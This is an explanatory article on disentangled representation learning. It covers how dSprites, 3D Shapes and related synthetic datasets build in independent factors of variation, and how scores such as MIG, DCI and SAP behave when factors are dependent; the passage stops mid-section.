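# Independence assumptions in disentanglement benchmarks such as dSprites and 3D Shapes

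## What is a disentangled representation, and why is it tested on synthetic images?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for the few underlying properties behind a large collection of data, such as the shape, size, colour and position of objects in pictures. A successful model turns each picture into a short list of numbers, each of which tracks one of those properties. Researchers have mostly tested such models on artificial images. Two of the best-known sets are dSprites, with flat shapes on a plain background, and 3D Shapes, with simple solids in a coloured room. Both were generated by computer programs and contain every combination of their properties exactly once, so knowing a shape's size does not help predict its position. In photographs, one property often does help predict another, and it is an open question how far good results on the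 artificial sets carry over to them.

### Factors, images and representations

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the two-step model of data generation that disentanglement research starts from. The first step draws a set of factors of variation, written z, from a probability distribution p(z). Each factor is a property that the image generator sets. The second step draws an image x from p(x|z), the distribution of images given those factors. An image has thousands of pixels but perhaps only five or six factors, so it seems worthwhile to infer the factors from the image.

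A representation is the vector of numbers that a trained model computes from an image, and each number in it is a latent dimension, or latent. For example, a white disc that can slide left and right and can grow or shrink has two factors, position and size. If a model outputs twice the size as its first latent and the position as its second, sliding the disc changes only the second latent, and growing it changes only the first. This representation is disentangled because each factor has its own latent. The order and scale of the latents don't matter. If another model outputs position plus size as one latent and position minus size as the other, sliding the disc changes both latents, and so does growing it, so the representation is entangled. It contains the same information, but recovering the position requires taking half the sum of the two latents.

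Locatello and colleagues note that no formal definition is generally accepted, though most authors share the intuition. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) give one precise definition in *Mechanistic Independence*. Let g be the true generator, which maps factors to images, and ĝ the learned decoder, which maps latents to images. The decoder is disentangled if g = ĝ ∘ h, where h maps factors to latents and each latent depends on only one factor. For example, h can double the size and swap the order of the factors, but it cannot combine factors into sums and differences.

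### From separate factors to independent latents

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, stated an aim that later work took up, which was to learn features that would serve many tasks, including ones nobody had yet thought of. A feature tailored to one task can discard information that another task may need. They concluded that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

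Bengio and colleagues wrote in their review that factors "tend to change independently of each other in the input distribution", and also that factors "interact in a complex web". They gave the example of light, shape and material: the shadow of one object can fall across another and look like an edge where there is none. The two remarks are compatible, because a lamp's position can be statistically unrelated to an object's shape even though the shadow depends on both. Independence is harder to reconcile with two other assumptions about the world that the review lists as useful. One is that concepts form a hierarchy, with abstract ones defined in terms of less abstract ones, and the other is that high-level factors have simple, typically linear, dependencies on each other. Bengio and colleagues called the question of how to turn the aim of disentangling into a training criterion "clearly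 open".

Later work mostly answered it by building on the remark about independent change. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, drew on a neuroscience theory that the sensory brain reduces redundancy by learning statistically independent components of its input, and they put a similar pressure on an artificial network. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, assumed that the factors vary independently and wanted one latent per factor, so the latents should be independent too. *Bayes-Factor-VAE* (2019) applies the same reasoning to faces. If the spread of poses is the same whatever the gender or expression, the latents should be independent, much as in independent component analysis (ICA), an older technique that separates mixed signals into statistically independent sources.

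If the factors are independent, a disentangled representation has independent latents, but independent latents need not be disentangled. For example, if the disc's position and size follow independent bell curves of equual width, their sum and difference are also independent, even though they form the entangled representation described earlier. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) themselves warned in *β-VAE* that ICA and similar methods readily produce independent components, which generally do not line up with the factors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, called independent latents "a good starting point" but conceded that there was "no strong evidence" linking them to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues later proved that independence cannot identify the true factors without further assumptions. Independence was probably attractive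 because a training procedure can measure it on unlabelled images.

### The training objectives

Most of the methods are versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses data into latent dimensions and reconstructs it, while keeping the latents close to a chosen distribution. One network, the encoder, takes an image and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, which together define a distribution q(z|x). A second network, the decoder, takes a sample z from that distribution and outputs a distribution over images, p(x|z). (The letter z now stands for the model's latents. Papers use it for both, because the model copies the two-step picture.) The chosen distribution, or prior, p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian whose dimensions are independent. Training maximises this quantity, averaged over all the images:

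E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over samples of z from q(z|x), and is high when the reconstruction is good. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. If the encoder output the prior for every image, this penalty would be zero, but the latents would contain no information about the image. Any departure from the prior increases the penalty, so the encoder learns to depart from it only where doing so improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the increase.

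The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues changes one number. It multiplies the penalty by a weight β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with β > 1

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. A larger β limits how much information the latents can carry and pulls them harder towards a prior with independent dimensions. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that the most economical code under this pressure gives each independent factor its own latent. In their 2016 experiments, they trained a network with ten latents on synthetic shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation. With β = 4, three latents each encoded one of the first three factors, two shared rotation, and the other five stayed at the prior. With β = 0, the representation was entangled. The heavier penalty also made reconstructions blurrier.

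Kim and Mnih explained where that price comes from. Averaged over the data set, the penalty is a sum of two parts: I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). The first part is the mutual information between images and latents, or how much the latents reveal about the image. In the second, q(z) is the distribution of latents over the whole data set. A large β penalises both, and penalising the first makes the model lose detail that it needs for reconstruction. Chen and colleagues split the second part further and isolated a term called the total correlation, which measures how far a set of variables is from independence:

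TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))

The product on the right is the distribution the latents would have if each kept its own distribution but was independent of the others. The total correlation is zero for two fair coins that land independently and one bit for two fair coins that always match.

Both groups then penalised this term specifically. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds it to the ordinary VAE objective with a weight γ:

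E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · TC(z)

The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues writes the VAE penalty out in its three parts and raises the weight on the middle one:

E[log p(x|z)] − I(x; z) − β · TC(z) − Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The last sum keeps the distribution of each individual latent close to its prior. The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ, but the methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly during training. FactorVAE shuffles each latent separately across a batch of images, which breaks any dependence between latents, and trains an extra network to distinguish the shuffled vectors from the originals. If the network can distinguish them, the latents are dependent. β-TCVAE instead applies a weighted formula to each batch, which gives a biased estimate but needs no extra network.

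Chen and colleagues also removed the mutual-information penalty and found no significant difference in performance, which suggests that the total correlation term matters most. But *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), which builds on the β-TCVAE, still describes the role of mutual information in disentangling as controversial.

Kim and Mnih describe a low total correlation as necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, pointing out that an encoder that ignores the image entirely has a total correlation of zero. Its necessity depends on their assumption that the underlying factors are independent. If large discs mostly appear on the right of the picture, latents that accurately encode position and size are themselves dependent, and the penalty pushes the model away from them.

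### Three meanings of "independent"

Authors use the word for three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One claim is that the factors are statistically independent, meaning that their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. Knowing the disc's size then does not help in guessing its position. Total correlation measures departures from this kind of independence. A survey, *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), notes that the factors behind real data can be causally related. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) states that independence rarely holds in practice, because factors are inherently related or happen to be correlated in the data set.

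A weaker claim than independence is that every combination of factor values can occur, however rarely. The set of combinations that can occur is called the support. If 95% of large discs sit on the right and 5% on the left, position and size are correlated, but no combination is missing. In the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues describe a simulator that draws shape, colour and size independently and produces a small green apple. They say that, because the draws are independent, it can also produce small red apples and big green ones. This inference is sound, but being able to produce every combination does not imply independence. A simulator could produce them all while making nine green apples for every red one among large apples and nine red for every green one among small apples. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* accordingly treats full support as a separate condition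 from independence.

Independence can also mean that each factor can change without changing the others. This is a property of the process that generates the image, so counting how often each combination of factors occurs cannot establish it. Matthes and colleagues define factors by how they act on the image, and their results hold however common or rare each combination is, even if the factors are correlated. The results also don't require every combination to exist. For example, if a disc may never touch the frame, the largest disc can never sit near the edge, but any permitted disc can still move a little without growing or grow a little without moving. Matthes and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of independence has no single definition, and they offer several. The strictest requires that no two factors affect the same pixel. Two objects that never overlap would meet this requirement,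 but the position and size of a single disc would not, because both affect the pixels along its outline.

An experiment in the 2016 paper by Higgins and colleagues shows that the first and third claims need not both hold. The images showed an amoeba with four arms of varying length. The lengths were tied together in pairs, so the network saw every length of each arm but never, for instance, a long third arm with a short fourth. A β-VAE used one latent for each pair rather than one for each arm, plus a third latent that switched between two halves of one pair's range. Higgins and colleagues counted this as a success because the model had found the two quantities that varied independently in the data. Somebody who thinks of each arm as a separate part that could be lengthened on its own would call the same representation entangled.

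This disagreement cannot arise on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Every combination of factor values appears once, so the factors are statistically independent and their support is complete. The program that draws the images also accepts each factor as a separate setting.

### Why the images are synthetic

Researchers use generated images mainly because a graphics program can supply the exact value of every factor. Checking whether a latent tracks only size requires knowing the true size in every image and, ideally, holding it fixed while everything else varies. The score in the β-VAE paper does this by comparing images that share the value of one factor. Photographs don't come with these values, and people who label them may disagree or overlook a factor.

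Without the true factor values, researchers usually vary one latent at a time and look at how the reconstructed image changes. Kim and Mnih (2018) considered this useful for spotting failures but too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms, since someone would have to inspect many image sequences for every model and training run. They still considered it the only viable option for data sets without known factors.

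Higgins and colleagues also used synthetic images in 2016 because they believed that a network needs to see objects change in small, continuous steps, as an infant does, and a program can produce as many steps as required. When they removed images from their set of shapes so that the steps became larger, disentanglement fell. The smaller number of images could not fully explain the drop, because the same network still succeeded on a subset that had about 55% of the images but kept the steps small.

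Kim and Mnih called their definition of disentanglement "clearly a simplistic one". They acknowledged that it allows neither correlations among factors nor hierarchies over them, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data sets. They defended it by arguing that robust disentanglement was not fully solved even in this simple setting, and that one obstacle was the lack of a sound quantitative score.

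## How do dSprites and 3D Shapes generate their images?

dSprites and 3D Shapes each use a short list of chosen factors with a limited number of values, and a program draws one image for every combination of those values. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) describes its data set as a "unit test" of disentanglement in unsupervised models. Programmers use unit tests to check one piece of a program on inputs with known answers. Failing such a test shows that something is wrong, but passing it gives little evidence about how the program handles other inputs.

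### The factors and the counts

A dSprites image is 64 pixels wide and 64 high, and every pixel is black or white. It contains one flat shape, or sprite, on a black background. Matthey and colleagues list six factors:

| dSprites factor | Number of values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | white |
| Shape | 3 | square, ellipse, heart |
| Scale | 6 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Orientation | 40 | 0 to 2π radians (a full turn) |
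| Horizontal position | 32 | 0 to 1 |
| Vertical position | 32 | 0 to 1 |

Colour has only one value, so the number of images is 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280. The position values 0 and 1 mark the ends of the permitted range rather than the edges of the picture. Google's *dSprites* (2017), a notebook for loading the data, averages thousands of images to show that no sprite crosses the frame. If large hearts were cut off at the edge, their size and shape would be harder to read there than in the middle.

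The 3D Shapes images have the same resolution but are in colour, and each contains a single solid in a room. Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, also list six factors:

| 3D Shapes factor | Number of values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Floor hue | 10 | 0 to 1 |
| Wall hue | 10 | 0 to 1 |
| Object hue | 10 | 0 to 1 |
| Scale | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| Shape | 4 | cube, cylinder, sphere, capsule |
| Orientation | 15 | −30 to 30 degrees |

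For 3D Shapes, the product is 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000. Burgess and Kim number the shapes from 0 to 3 but don't name them. The names come from TalBarami's *msd_3dshapes*, an adapted version of the data. A scale of 0 presumably means the smallest object.

For dSprites, Matthey and colleagues chose the smallest steps between values that still changed the pixels. Higgins and colleagues, who used the images to test the β-VAE, wanted sprites to move, grow and turn smoothly. Large steps had hurt disentanglement in their 2016 experiments, so the small steps make the test easier than one with sparse views of each object. Burgess and Kim document no such rule for 3D Shapes, which covers the whole range of colours with ten hues.

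### Why the full grid makes the factors independent

If a dSprites image is picked uniformly at random, learning that it contains a heart leaves all 32 horizontal positions equally likely. Hearts appear in 245,760 images, a third of the dataset, with 6 × 40 × 32 = 7,680 of them at each horizontal position. The chance of a given position among hearts is therefore 7,680 / 245,760 = 1/32, the same as among all images (23,040 / 737,280).

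The same calculation works for any factors, because fixing a factor just removes its number from the product. If there are K factors and factor i has nᵢ possible values, the probability of any particular combination is

P(v₁, …, v_K) = 1/(n₁ × … × n_K) = (1/n₁) × … × (1/n_K) = P(v₁) × … × P(v_K)

The factors are therefore independent, and their total correlation is exactly zero.

Including every combination of factor values exactly once is a stronger condition than independence, because it also makes each factor uniform. Duplicating every image of a square would make squares more common than hearts, but the factors would remain independent, so knowing the shape would still not help predict the position.

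*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) describes the 3D Shapes factors as "sampled uniformly and independently of each other". This is true of a random draw from the finished dataset, but its makers included every combination of factor values once instead of sampling them. If they had drawn 480,000 combinations at random, about 37% of the possible ones would have been missing and others would have appeared several times. Having every combination is convenient for scoring. A function in the loading notebook, *3D Shapes Dataset*, holds one factor at a chosen value and draws all the others independently, and every combination it draws has an image.

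Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* that the full grid fixes a uniform distribution over factor combinations, so any other distribution requires discarding images. Holding most factors fixed also leaves few images. Varying only object hue and scale in 3D Shapes leaves 80, and varying only scale and orientation in dSprites leaves 240. Gupta and colleagues consider both too few to train a model.

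Factors that are statistically independent in these datasets can still interact in their effect on the pixels. For example, if a coloured object sits on a black background, a small change of hue affects every pixel the object covers, and the number of those pixels grows with the square of the object's scale s. The resulting distance between images (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) is therefore proportional to s. A small change of scale affects only a thin band along the outline, whose length grows in proportion to s, so the distance is proportional to √s. Doubling s therefore doubles the effect of hue but increases the effect of scale by a factor of only about 1.4. The grid determines how often each hue is paired with each size, which has no influence on this interaction.

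### The assumptions built into the design

Independence is only one of the assumptions that a researcher accepts by using these images. The design combines seven:

- The factors are independent. Large sprites are no more common on the left than on the right.
- The support is complete. A model meets an unfamiliar combination only if somebody deliberately withholds it during training.
- Every factor is present in every image. Each sprite has an orientation and each room has a floor hue. No property applies to hearts alone, unlike in Spaceshapes, a later synthetic set with factors specific to each shape.
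- The number of factors is fixed. The theory behind the β-VAE allows for extra, dependent factors that the model may leave entangled, but Higgins and colleagues chose dSprites because it has "no confounding factors" beyond the five that vary.
- The labels are exact. Each one is the setting that the program used to draw the image.
- The rendering is noiseless. There is one image for each setting, so the distribution p(x|z) puts all its probability on a single picture.
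- Each image contains one object. There is never any doubt about whose position a latent encodes, and no object hides another.

Even exact labels can name an arbitrary choice of factors. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), several of whom helped make the two data sets, point out in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* that the usual scores accept only one "canonical" list of factors. They consider it equally valid to describe colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, but a model scores lower if it finds a description other than the one in the labels.

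Position raises a similar problem, since two diagonal directions locate a sprite just as well as horizontal and vertical ones. According to a comment in the Google notebook, the permitted positions cover a square, which makes latents aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes more likely. Because the square's sides run along those axes, horizontal and vertical positions are independent, but the two diagonal coordinates are not. A sprite in a corner is at the end of one diagonal and has no room to move in the direction of the other. If the positions filled a disc instead, all directions would be equivalent.

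Although the images contain no noise, *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) reports visible jagged edges in dSprites, especially after rotation and rescaling, because the pixel grid is coarse. The paper redraws the sprites at four times the resolution and then shrinks them. The same settings always give the same jagged edges, but the jaggedness makes a sprite's outline change slightly in ways that the ideal shape does not.

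Other researchers have altered dSprites to drop particular assumptions. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) describes two variants. Color dSprites gives each sprite a random colour. Scream dSprites uses a random piece of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as the background and shows the sprite as a region of inverted colour. The original factor labels do not describe these colours and backgrounds, so one setting of the factors can produce many images. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) describes Multi-dSprites, in which each image has two to five sprites that can cover one another.

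### Orientation depends on shape

Even the unaltered dSprites labels do not quite fit the design. Colour is the harmless case, since it is constant and so trivially independent of the other factors, and no latent could track it. Higgins and colleagues count five factors rather than six, and TensorFlow's catalogue leaves colour out of the labels.

Orientation is a more serious problem. A square looks the same after a turn of 90 degrees and an ellipse after 180, while a heart needs a full turn. You therefore can't tell from a picture of a square whether the program turned it by 10 degrees or by 100. In Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE, two latents encoded rotation, apparently as the sine and cosine of an angle, and their values repeated every full turn for hearts, every half turn for ellipses and every quarter turn for squares. Recovering the orientation label from those latents requires knowing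 the shape, and even then the answer is unique only for hearts.

Researchers have handled orientation in different ways. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only orientations between 0 and 90 degrees, which leaves 184,320 images. *DSReg* (2026) also limits orientation to a quarter turn, on the grounds that orientation over a full turn "is not a function of the image". *DAReN* (2021) ignores orientation. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) keeps all the images but merges labels, so that squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees share one.

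Restricting all three shapes to a quarter turn produces a smaller full grid, on which the factors remain independent, but hearts lose three quarters of their orientations. Merging labels keeps all the heart orientations but makes orientation depend on shape. For example, a label of 200 degrees rules out a square, because squares then have labels only within a quarter turn. Over a full turn, orientation labels cannot be both independent of shape and consistent with what is visible in the image.

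The dSprites metadata in the Google notebook include both 0 and 6.28318531, which is 2π, among the 40 orientations. The steps between them are therefore 2π/39, or about 9.2 degrees, and the first and last orientations are the same. A program without noise should draw the same picture for both. If it did, 3 × 6 × 32 × 32 = 18,432 images, one in every forty, are exact copies of others under a different label, which conflicts with the statement by Matthey and colleagues that all pixel outputs differ. This duplication is inferred from the labels, and rounding errors in the drawing program could have changed a few pixels, so only a comparison of the stored images can show whether the copies are exact. The factors would be independent in either case, but one visible orientation would be twice as common as the rest.

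The 39 steps also mean that no square in the set is rotated by exactly 90 degrees; the nearest rotations are about 83.1 and 92.3 degrees. A square rotated by 92.3 degrees looks like one rotated by 2.3 degrees, which is almost the same as an unrotated square. If the square is 20 pixels wide, a 2.3-degree rotation moves its corners by roughly half a pixel, which may change very few pixels. The images might therefore contain a faint trace of the full orientation label, but the order of the labels is misleading because two nearly identical squares can have labels ten steps apart, while squares with neighbouring labels differ by 9.2 degrees.

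### Hue wraps around

Hue is circular too. It is an angle on the colour wheel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with red at both ends. Burgess and Kim describe ten values "linearly spaced in [0, 1]". If these included both 0 and 1, red would appear twice in each of the three hue factors, and the 480,000 images would include only 9 × 9 × 9 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 349,920 different ones.

3D Shapes probably does not repeat a hue. In TalBarami's adapted version, the hue labels run from 0.0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with no 1.0, and a comment in the makers' loading notebook identifies the first floor hue as red. The labels of an adapted copy are indirect evidence, but they indicate ten distinct hues equally spaced around the color wheel. The dSprites orientations would also have been distinct and equally spaced around the circle if the makers had left out 2π.

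Even without duplicates, the numerical values don't reflect that hue 0.9 is as close to 0.0 as 0.1 is. In a thesis on representations that respect such symmetries, Tonnaer treats orientation in dSprites and all the hues in 3D Shapes as cyclic. Scale and position are not cyclic, and neither is orientation in 3D Shapes, which covers only 60 degrees. Shape is categorical, so its numbers have no meaningful order.

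A latent is a single number, so it cannot follow a cyclic factor all the way round the circle without a jump. The β-VAE's two rotation latents avoid the jump, but then no single latent represents rotation. Gupta and colleagues found that a β-VAE's main hue latent covered only part of the colour wheel.

### Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D

Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D, which researchers often use alongside dSprites and 3D Shapes, have the same grid design with more complicated objects. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduces MPI3D and describes the two older data sets.

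Cars3D consists of 17,568 computer renderings of cars, with three factors. According to the 2019 paper, they come from 199 digital car models seen from 24 angles, 15 degrees apart. The total matches a grid of 183 cars, 24 angles and 4 camera elevations, so some of the 199 models were probably left out. The identity of the car is a single factor that covers every difference between models, such as body and colour. Duan and colleagues note that the full set of attribute labels is not available. Cars3D therefore relaxes the assumption that the labels list every factor. Its unlisted properties also lack complete support, because a body and a colour from different models never appear together.

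SmallNORB contains images of 50 toys in five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. Cameras recorded each toy under 6 lighting conditions, from 9 elevations and 18 directions, for a published total of 48,600 images (50 × 6 × 9 × 18). The directions run from 0 to 340 degrees in steps of 20, so none repeats. Because the toys are physical objects, SmallNORB relaxes the assumption of noiseless rendering. The toys also differ in more ways than their labels record. A toy's number within its category has no meaning across categories, because the third car and the third airplane share nothing in particular.

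For MPI3D, the researchers built a closed, evenly lit box in which a robotic arm holds up one 3D-printed object at a time. The seven factors are the object's colour (6 values), shape (6) and size (2), the camera height (3), the background colour (3), and the angles of two arm joints (40 each). The paper mentions four shapes but names six, and six matches the published total of 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800. The researchers photographed every combination and also made two simulated versions of the full set, one realistic and one simple.

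MPI3D also relaxes the assumption of noiseless rendering, because its photographs contain imperfections from cameras and real surfaces. Its other assumptions are close to those of dSprites, but it corrects one fault in the dSprites labels. All the objects in MPI3D have some rotational symmetry, but the researchers arranged the arm so that it never turns an object around one of its axes of symmetry, which keeps every joint angle visible in the image.

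All three datasets keep their labeled factors independent. The MPI3D paper does mention a limit to treating factors as separate, with the connected joints of a robot arm as its example. Such factors may form a hierarchy, and it may then be possible to change them without affecting the rest only if the whole hierarchy counts as one component. MPI3D still lists the two joints as separate factors and includes every combination of their angles.

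## What do disentanglement scores measure?

Because dSprites and 3D Shapes have exact labels, researchers can compare every latent with every factor and summarise the result as a number, usually between 0 and 1. Different scores test different properties, three of which Almudévar and Ortega (2024) describe in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*. Modularity means that each latent carries information about at most one factor. Compactness means that a single latent carries all the information about a factor. Explicitness means that the representation as a whole contains all the information about the factors. A model that spreads hue over two latents used for nothing else is modular but not compact.

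The usual versions of these properties assume independent factors, and a small example shows where each score relies on that. Suppose every image has two binary factors, a and b. Each is 0 in half of the images, and the two agree in 90% of them, so both are 0 in 45% of the images, both are 1 in 45%, and each mismatched combination makes up 5%. The first latent copies a and the second copies b, without errors. This representation is perfectly disentangled, because changing either factor in the generator changes only the latent that copies it. A good metric should therefore give it a score of 1.

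### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih introduced this score together with their FactorVAE model in 2018. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), which still uses it, describes the steps:

1. Pick a factor, hold it at one value, and draw a batch of images in which all the other factors vary.
2. Encode the images and divide each latent by its standard deviation over the whole data set.
3. Find the latent with the lowest variance in the batch.
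4. Repeat this for many batches, and learn to predict the fixed factor from the index of that latent.

The score is the accuracy of the predictions on new batches. According to *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey, the best possible predictor here is a majority vote. If latent 3 usually varies least when size is fixed, it stands for size. Several latents can stand for the same factor, so the score does not test compactness.

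The first step relies on the full grid. With an ordinary collection of images, a researcher could only select those that share a value of a, and b would then vary less as well. In the example, the second latent's variance after the division in step 2 falls from 1 to 0.36. The first latent doesn't vary at all, so the vote is still correct and the score is 1. But the vote is now wrong if encoder noise makes up more than 36% of the first latent's variance, because the second latent then varies less than the first.

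### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, tests compactness. For each factor, it takes the two latents that carry the most information about it and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger. It then divides by the factor's entropy H, the number of bits needed to specify its value, and averages over the K factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

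Here vₖ is a factor, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the most and second most informative latents for it. Latents take continuous values, so researchers first sort these values into bins. *From Core to Detail* (2026), for instance, uses 20,000 images and 20 bins with the same number of values in each.

In the example, a is equally often 0 and 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The first latent copies a and carries the whole bit. The second latent copies b, which matches a 90% of the time. Once b is known, the remaining uncertainty about a is

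−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

The second latent therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about a. The gap is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469, and dividing by a's entropy of 1 bit leaves it unchanged. The calculation for b is the same, so MIG is 0.469. If a and b were independent, the second latent would carry no information about a, and MIG would be 1.

The encoder is perfect in both cases, so the entire drop comes from the data. The drop grows as the factors become more dependent, with the same encoder scoring 0.811 if the factors agree 75% of the time and 0.081 if they agree 99% of the time.

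MIG can even be higher for an entangled representation than for a perfect one. For example, the first latent could copy a as before, while the second is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. Changing a then changes both latents. The second latent is 1 in 10% of the images whatever the value of a or b, so on its own it carries no information about either. The gap for a is 1 − 0 = 1, and the gap for b is 0.531 − 0 = 0.531, because the copy of a partly predicts b. MIG is the average, 0.766, which is well above the 0.469 of the perfect representation. When the factors are independent, the perfect representation correctly scores higher, at 1 compared with 0.5. The entangled latents are also statistically independent of each other, which the total correlation penalty in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE favours.

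### DCI, SAP and InfoMEC

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and Eastwood and Williams introduced it in 2018. Its three parts correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. The calculation starts by training a predictor for each factor that takes all the latents as input. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses gradient-boosted decision trees, with 10,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. Each predictor yields a number Rᵢⱼ for how much latent i contributed to predicting factor j. Dividing the numbers for one latent by their sum turns them into shares pᵢⱼ, and the disentanglement of that latent is

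Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log K

Dᵢ equals 1 if latent i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall disentanglement score is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each latent's total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor across latents, and informativeness measures how accurately the latents predict the factors. A single number reported as "DCI" is often the disentanglement score alone.

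DCI handles the example better than MIG. A decision tree that predicts a from both latents can use only the first and make no errors, so the second gets no importance and the score is 1. For the representation whose second latent records the mismatch, a tree that measures importance by reduction in entropy gives about 0.29. DCI thus ranks the two representations correctly, but it has trouble when the dependence is exact. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that if one factor is an invertible function of another, and the predictor is flexible enough to find the relationship, DCI disentanglement falls below 1 even for a perfect encoder, because either latent then predicts both factors.

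The choice of score can change which model looks best. In *From Core to Detail*, a new model spreads each 3D Shapes hue evenly over two latents. A circular factor such as hue needs two latents, but the model's MIG is lower than that of three VAEs because the second latent is as informative about the hue as the first. Each latent still encodes only one hue, and one version of the model has the highest DCI score of the models compared, 0.52 against 0.42 for β-TCVAE. Its FactorVAE score of 0.80 is close to the best VAE's 0.83.

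The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score resembles MIG but replaces mutual information with how well each latent alone predicts the factor. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes a version based on R², the share of a factor's variance that a latent explains. In the example, the second latent explains 64% of the variance of a, so SAP is 0.36. *Decafs* (2026) describes a version that uses a decision tree for factors with discrete values.

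InfoMEC, from 2023, reports modularity, explicitness and compactness separately. Joshi and colleagues class it with MIG among the scores based on mutual information. An older modularity score, which *GDLAM* (2026) applies to codes for robot actions, is computed from the mutual information between each latent and each factor. It is 1 for a latent that is informative about exactly one factor and 0 for a latent equally informative about all of them. In the example, both latents are informative about both factors, so even a perfect representation cannot reach 1. Any measure of modularity or compactness built on such pairwise information has the same problem. Explicitness does not, because it only concerns whether the factors can be recovered.

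### Flaws that remain when the factors are independent

Mahon and colleagues found two faults that are unrelated to correlated data. One is that most scores match each factor to its most informative latent without checking whether that latent is already matched to another factor. In their example, the data set contains blue and yellow squares and circles. A model's first latent predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, and its second latent is noise. This model has a MIG of 0.189 and a SAP of 0.25. If the second latent instead predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the model is closer to having one latent for each factor, yet MIG drops to about 0.13 and SAP to 0.15, because the gap between the two latents in predicting shape has narrowed.

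They propose matching all the factors at once, giving each a different latent, and choosing the matching with the highest total mutual information. The problem affects trained models too. In a β-TCVAE trained on 3D Shapes, the usual procedure assigned size and one of the colours to the same latent.

Scores that examine one latent at a time also miss information that several latents hold jointly. If a factor is 1 exactly when two latents differ, neither latent alone carries any information about it, but together they determine it. If a factor already has its own latent, adding such a pair to encode it again would not change MIG.

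Mahon and colleagues proposed two scores that test whether a model encodes each factor in a single latent. Single-neuron classification (SNC) is the accuracy with which the latent matched to a factor predicts it, adjusted so that guessing scores 0. Neuron knockout (NK) is the drop in a small neural network's accuracy when that latent is removed from its input. For a β-VAE trained on 3D Shapes, a network given all the latents predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy on average, but SNC was only 19.9 out of 100 and NK was only 8 points. The latents together contained the information about the factors, but the information about each factor was not concentrated in one latent. PartedVAE, which was trained with some labels, scored 68.3 on SNC and 41.8 on NK.

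A test of whether the new scores were useful withheld one combination of size and shape at a time during training, then measured how accurately a classifier could recognise it from the representation. Across six models and three data sets, the correlation with this accuracy was 0.85 for SNC, 0.72 for NK, 0.57 for MIG, 0.49 for DCI and 0.31 for SAP. This ranking is uncertain because accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D was mostly no better than guessing, so much of the evidence comes from the six models tested on 3D Shapes. On that data set alone, the correlation was 0.85 for SNC, 0.82 for DCI completeness and 0.80 for MIG, and six models are too few to distinguish values that close.

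The two new scores also differ in how they handle correlated factors. In the example with a and b, SNC is correctly 1, but NK is too low. Without the first latent, a network can still guess a from the copy of b with 90% accuracy, or 0.8 after adjusting for chance. The drop is therefore only 0.2, instead of the 1 it would be if the factors were independent.

### Scores designed for dependent factors

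Almudévar and Ortega take a different approach, in which a latent may carry information about other factors as long as that information comes from its own factor. A banana-shaped fruit is probably yellow, so even a latent that encodes nothing but shape says something about colour. They define two quantities for latent zⱼ and factor yᵢ, where x is the image:

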